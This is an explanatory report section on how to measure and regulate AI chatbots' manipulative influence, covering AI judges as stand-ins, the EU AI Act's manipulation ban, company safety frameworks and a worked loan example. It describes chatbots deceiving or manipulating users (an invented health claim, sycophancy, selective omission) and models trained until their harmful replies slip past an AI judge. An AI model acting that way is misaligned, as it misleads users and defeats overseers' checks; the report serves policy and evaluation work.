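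Models may also miss harm that is limited to certain people. *The AI interviewer* reports that when GPT-4 simulated 154 psychology experiments, it reproduced 76 percent of the main effects but only 47 percent of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. If a chatbot harmed only people who were already depressed, that would be an interaction. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that simulated surveys also tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some answers look almost universal.

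### A test from medicine

Medical researchers have long faced the same problem. They may measure whether a cancer drug shrinks tumours, a *surrogate endpoint*, instead of waiting years to see whether it helps patients live longer. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) warns that a treatment can improve the surrogate while harming patients. For example, patients with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, but drugs that suppressed those heartbeats increased deaths in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which reported its first results in 1989.

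A surrogate must predict what a treatment will do, as well as which patients will do badly. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026) makes this point about AI models that predict patients' outcomes. To check that a surrogate predicts treatment effects, researchers compare many trials and see whether the treatments that improved the surrogate most also helped patients most. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) applies this idea, called *trial-level surrogacy*, to tests of language models.

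Differences between systems' scores on an AI stand-in must predict differences in the systems' effects on people, including for systems that nobody used to develop the measure. Suppose an AI judge flags conversations as manipulative, and researchers also measure how many users hold a certain false belief afterwards. Suppose also that 14 percent of a control group without a chatbot hold that belief.

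| Chatbot | Conversations flagged | Belief among flagged users | Belief among other users | Belief among all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 30% | 10% | 14% |
| B | 5% | 30% | 13% | 14% |
| C | 2% | 30% | 18% | 18% |

With every chatbot, flagged users are more likely to hold the false belief, so the flag correlates with harm. But chatbots A and B have no average effect on belief. One user in five is already suspicious before the conversation, and these users have a 30 percent chance of holding the false belief whatever the chatbot writes. Chatbot A agrees with them in emphatic language, which the judge flags. Chatbot B's developer has toned down the language, which removes three quarters of the flags without changing what any user believes.

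Chatbot C uses calm, one-sided arguments that the judge seldom flags, and it raises the number of people who hold the false belief by 4 in every 100. A developer who chose the chatbot with the fewest flags would release the only one that does harm on average.

To find this out, researchers would need to score a range of chatbots with the judge and test each one in an experiment on people. They could use some of the chatbots to work out how the score relates to the effect on people, then check how well that relationship predicts the effects of the rest. The most informative chatbots to keep for this check are those that work differently from the others, as C does, because a developer's next model may also work differently.

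The sample size in such a test is the number of systems, not the number of conversations. About 60 percent of the 1.5 million conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied were with a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those conversations provide a lot of evidence about how people used that model, but very little about whether a model with a lower score would do less harm.

The number of factual claims in a conversation is the closest thing to a stand-in that has passed part of this test. It helped to predict how persuasive different chatbots were in the political experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. But it measures persuasion rather than harm, and the results of *Just the Facts* suggest that it may not work for other topics.

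A stand-in can also work for some people and fail for others. *SurroPilot* (2026) notes that the link between a surrogate and patients' outcomes can vary substantially between groups of cancer patients with different tumour biology. Researchers who had checked a judge against experiments on healthy adults would need to check it separately for teenagers or people with a history of psychosis.

### Training a model against the stand-in

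Even a stand-in that passes this test can stop working once developers train a model to get good scores from it. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 replies from a model distort people's beliefs, and an AI judge catches 80 of them. The developer then trains the model until the judge flags none. If half of those 80 replies become accurate and the other half only become subtler, 60 harmful replies remain, including the 20 the judge always missed. The score would be perfect, but the number of harmful replies would have fallen by only 40 percent.

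The usual training signals don't reliably solve the problem either. Developers often train chatbots with a *preference model*, a program that predicts which replies people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 test prompts that invited Claude to confirm doubtful beliefs or take over personal decisions, and generated 32 replies to each. Choosing the replies that a standard preference model scored highest didn't substantially change the share that did what the prompts invited, even though developers had trained that model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies.

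Optimising against a predictor can work when the predictor has learned from effects on people and the developer wants to increase the effect. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, for example, used such a predictor to make chatbots more persuasive. The same approach could help someone cause harm. Bickley notes that Ashokkumar's team tested whether GPT-4 could identify the social media posts most likely to put people off Covid vaccines, and warns that a model that refuses to write such posts might still help someone choose among them.

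A developer is less likely to fool itself if it keeps a second judge out of training and uses it only for checks. But two judges built from similar models may miss the same things, just as the eight models in the r/ChangeMyView study made many of the same mistakes. A new experiment on people after training is a safer check. Stand-ins can still make that experiment cheaper by narrowing dozens of versions down to a few, as long as the developer also tests some that scored well, because any harm the stand-ins missed would be in those.

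## What proof of harm do laws and company safety rules ask for?

Rules about harmful influence differ mainly in what an authority has to prove. Some ban a technique or require a warning, and a transcript may be enough to show a breach. Others require proof of intent, a likely effect, or an actual injury. The European Union's ban on manipulative AI combines several of these requirements, so a breach is hard to prove even when nobody disputes what the chatbot wrote.

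### The EU's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025. Companies that break it risk a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In its guidelines on the Act's prohibitions, the European Commission divides the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
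2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

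The guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator notes in Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, so courts may read the Act differently.

Evidence of a technique can come from transcripts, the system's instructions and its training. The Commission says a technique can be "purposefully" manipulative even if no human meant to manipulate. A system may learn manipulation from its training data or because manipulative replies earn better ratings. The behaviour does not count if it is incidental and the provider took suitable precautions. This distinction will be hard to apply. Sycophancy, for example, can be both an unplanned by-product of training on users' ratings and something the system learned from those ratings.

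The third condition includes the counterfactual. The Commission's original proposal covered only systems intended to change behaviour, and later amendments added those that have that effect, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Either the objective or the effect is now enough. An authority can show an objective from a system's design, for example if a chatbot's advertisements exploit users' emotional dependence. It can show an effect using scientific knowledge and information about how the system influences people in real life. The effect need not have happened yet if there are sufficient signs that it is likely.

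A randomised experiment is therefore not required, though it would be the most direct evidence that people made a decision they would not otherwise have made. Most of the persuasion experiments would be less useful to an authority because they measured opinions on a scale, and a distorted belief matters under Article 5 only if it also distorts what someone does.

The authority normally asks how the system would affect an average member of the group it reaches. The Commission takes this approach from consumer law, where the test is not statistical, so no particular percentage of people has to be misled. If the manipulation is personalised, the authority can consider the effect on specific individuals instead.

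The harm in the fourth condition can be physical, psychological or financial. The Commission considers how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Bruises and temporary discomfort are usually not serious enough. *Recital 29*, part of the Act's preamble, adds that harms may accumulate over time, which matters for companion chatbots. But the guidelines require the effect on individuals to be significant in each case, so a chatbot that cost ten million people one euro each would probably not be banned.

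The link between technique and harm has to be plausible, and the authority also considers whether the company could have foreseen the harm and whether it tried to prevent it. A plausible link is easier to prove than causation in a lawsuit over one person's injury. The Commission's example is a well-being chatbot that encourages certain users to exercise to excess without rest or water. If the company took no suitable precautions, the ban applies even if the company meant no harm and no user has yet had a heart attack.

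### Persuasion, vulnerability and enforcement

The Commission treats persuasion as lawful if it is open about its aims, gives relevant and accurate information, and lets people judge for themselves. Such persuasion may appeal to emotion as well as reason. Advertising is not manipulative in itself, and compliance with consumer and data protection law counts in a company's favour.

Even manipulation falls outside the ban if it is unlikely to do significant harm. One of the Commission's examples is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. By the same reasoning, the chatbot that invented lung damage to make a smoker quit might fall outside the ban, although it plainly deceived her.

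Article 5(1)(b) protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. A system violates it if it exploits that vulnerability and, again, distorts behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The authority does not have to show that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision, since these people may already find such decisions harder.

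Temporary unemployment and heavy debt can count as economic situations, but loneliness does not, because anyone can be lonely. Exploiting lonely adults could still fall under Article 5(1)(a). To prove exploitation, an authority would need evidence about how the system selects or treats vulnerable people. A worse average result for poor users does not automatically prove it, but a company that knows about serious harm to them and does nothing would find it harder to defend itself.

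In June 2026, the European Parliament voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to amend the Act (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The Council of member states gave its final approval later that month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The amendments delay some of the Act's other duties and ban "nudifier" apps and the use of AI to create child sexual abuse material, but they do not change the Act's conditions for prohibiting manipulation.

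Enforcement has so far focused on dangers other than manipulation. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations. The investigation may clarify the Commission's powers over AI developers, but it won't show how much evidence of manipulation the law requires.

### What developers must assess before release

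The AI Act also has rules for general-purpose models, which companies can build into many products. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help developers comply. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models, which could pose a *systemic risk*, meaning large-scale harm across society. Signing the code is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it.

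Signatories to the Code must always assess four risks, according to the Georgetown University research centre CSET: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For manipulation, the Code covers models that could help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. This includes a tool that could mislead millions of voters, but one customer's bad purchase is too small to count.

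For each risk, the developer has to write scenarios of how the harm could happen, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains. The developer then tests the model, estimates how likely and severe the harm is, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. According to the law firm BCLP, the developer sends a report on this process to the Commission's AI Office before the model goes on the market.

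The Code requires state-of-the-art evaluations but not experiments with human participants. Studies of people are one option, alongside question sets, simulations and attempts to make the model misbehave. A developer could therefore try to meet the requirement with an AI judge or simulated users, even though these can miss an output's effect on real people. The AI Office could object that such a test is not rigorous enough to assess manipulation.

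Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect AI models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). On 1 September, it sent requests for information to more than 30 companies, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026).

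### Three companies' own rules

Google DeepMind added manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). The framework sets *critical capability levels*, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. The manipulation level, which King describes as exploratory, concerns models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm. Version 3.1, from April 2026, still lists manipulation as a misuse risk, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary.

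Google reported that neither Gemini 3 Pro nor Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached this level. Its evidence includes experiments on people, which is more than the Code strictly requires. But an odds ratio of 3.6 for changing people's beliefs isn't enough alone to establish whether severe harm is likely, because that also depends on who would use the model, on how many people, and for what. The level is also poorly suited to unplanned harm, such as a sycophantic model confirming its users' delusions, because it focuses on misuse.

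OpenAI originally tracked persuasion as one of the main dangers of new models under its Preparedness Framework, but removed it from the framework in April 2025. Under the revised framework, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

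This has some merit, because a false belief can be easier to reverse than a poisoning, as the corrections after the conspiracy experiments showed, and a company can suspend a propagandist's account. But the last criterion tends to exclude harms that build up slowly, even if they become serious. Because OpenAI has signed the Code, it must assess manipulation for the EU anyway.

The Responsible Scaling Policy, in which Anthropic sets its safety thresholds, has none for manipulation. The company relies more on its constitution, which says Claude should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and should not create false impressions, even through true statements or selective emphasis. Anthropic also studies real conversations, as Sharma and colleagues did. The constitution covers subtler deception than a threshold for severe harm would, but Anthropic only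 trains Claude to follow it and does not promise to withhold a model that sometimes falls short.

### Laws that require conduct

Some American states avoid having to prove an effect by requiring companies to take specific steps. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, has applied since January 2026. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that it is an AI. The operator must also have a published protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts that includes referring users to crisis services. At least every three hours, the operator must remind users it knows to be minors to take a break.

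New York's similar law requires operators of AI companions to notify users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. Operators also need a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day without showing that a missing notice or protocol hurt anyone.

California also lets users sue without waiting for a regulator, as Mills (2026) points out in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*. The law makes it easy to prove that a company broke the rule, but users can sue only if the breach injured them, and they must prove that it did to get compensation.

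The EU may soon combine both approaches. In September 2026, the Commission proposed a KIDS Act for chatbots that minors can use. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, describes two of its rules. One would forbid companies from simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies", so they would have to predict an effect that might take months to appear. The other, which an inspector could mostly check in minutes, would stop chatbots from using what a minor told them in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it.

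### One loan under eight rules

Suppose an online shop in the EU has an AI assistant that answers questions about paying by instalments. It correctly says that the shop's loan needs no deposit and costs nothing for three months, but leaves out that the interest rate then jumps to 35 percent. The loan is unsuitable for most people who take it, because they can't repay it in three months.

The shop randomly assigns 20,000 customers to this assistant or to one that also explains the later interest. In the first group, 12 percent take the loan, compared with 9 percent in the second, a difference of 3 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval about 2.2 to 3.8).

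| Rule | Is it broken? | What evidence is missing? |
|---|---|---|
| EU consumer law | Probably | Whether customers saw the full cost before they signed |
| AI Act, manipulation | Possibly | What borrowers lost, and why the assistant left out the interest |
| AI Act, vulnerability | Not on these facts | Whether the assistant targeted people in debt, for example |
| Code of Practice | Not by the shop | Whether the model's developer assessed manipulation properly |
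| Google DeepMind's level | No | Whether the model could do severe harm on a large scale |
| OpenAI's framework | No, persuasion is not tracked | None that would change the answer |
| Anthropic's constitution | Yes, if the assistant runs on Claude | Only the full conversations |
| California and New York | No, a shop's assistant is not a companion | None that would change the answer |

Consumer law is the most promising route. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a shop may not mislead by omission if this is likely to make an average consumer buy something they otherwise would not. The EU's Court of Justice has held that even accurate information can mislead, depending on how a trader presents it. The directive sets no threshold of significant harm, and it requires weaker evidence than the experiment provides. The shop's best defence is that the loan agreement stated the interest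 clearly. To test that defence, researchers could ask borrowers, just before they sign, what they think the loan will cost.

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a November proposal to replace the directive, would keep the same rule on omissions and add rules on manipulative design and unfair personalisation.

The experiment provides only part of the proof an authority needs under the AI Act. It shows that about 300 of the 1,200 borrowers in the first group would not have taken the loan with full information, assuming that the fuller answer never encouraged anyone to borrow. It doesn't show how much they lost. If each paid €500 more than they would have otherwise, an authority should consider that €500, which could be a significant loss for a family already behind with the rent, rather than the average loss of €15 across all 10,000 customers in the group.

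The omission also has to count as a deceptive or purposefully manipulative technique. An instruction to the assistant not to mention interest would be strong evidence that it does. If the assistant left interest out without being told to, the shop could say the omission was incidental, but that defence becomes much weaker if the shop sees the test results and keeps using the assistant.

The Commission gives a similar example for Article 5(1)(b), in which a company uses an algorithm to target advertisements for predatory loans at people in poor neighbourhoods who are in serious financial trouble. The shop's assistant, however, gives everyone the same answer. An authority would need evidence that the assistant treated vulnerable customers differently, or that the shop knew they were suffering serious losses and did nothing.

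### Should rules target conduct or effects?

The case for conduct rules is that companies know in advance what they must do, and inspectors can check whether they did it before anyone gets hurt. A single conversation without a required notice is enough to show a violation. The EU may use this approach more widely. A leaked draft of the Digital Fairness Act would have blacklisted ten manipulative design practices, according to Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026).

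But required conduct doesn't always prevent harm. In the experiments, some warnings weakened the AI's influence and others made no difference. The loan assistant could announce that it is an AI in every message and still sell just as many loans. A conduct rule can even create a new danger. Roeingh points out that a chatbot without memory could miss that a child had mentioned suicide the night before, which is why the proposed ban on memory has an exception for safety.

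Rules based on effects can cover methods that no lawmaker thought of, and they leave companies free to use techniques that turn out to be harmless or helpful. But they require proof of harm, which is hard to get because harms may take months to appear, rare ones need enormous studies to detect, and the company usually holds the best data.

Such rules can also discourage companies from looking for harm. If the shop had never run its experiment, the authority would have much less evidence against it. The AI Act reduces this problem by covering effects that are reasonably likely, but without the company's records, a regulator would still struggle to show that an effect was reasonably likely.

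One solution is to require companies to run the test. The Code and the KIDS Act proposal partly do this by requiring companies to assess risks before release, but they largely let companies decide how to measure an effect and how large an effect is acceptable. A stricter rule could set both in advance, for example by requiring the shop to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its assistant raises loan sales by less than one percentage point compared with full information. With about 13,000 customers in each group, an assistant that had no effect would pass about 80 percent of the time. A large online shop could run that test in days, but a chatbot company could not do the same for a harm as rare as psychosis.
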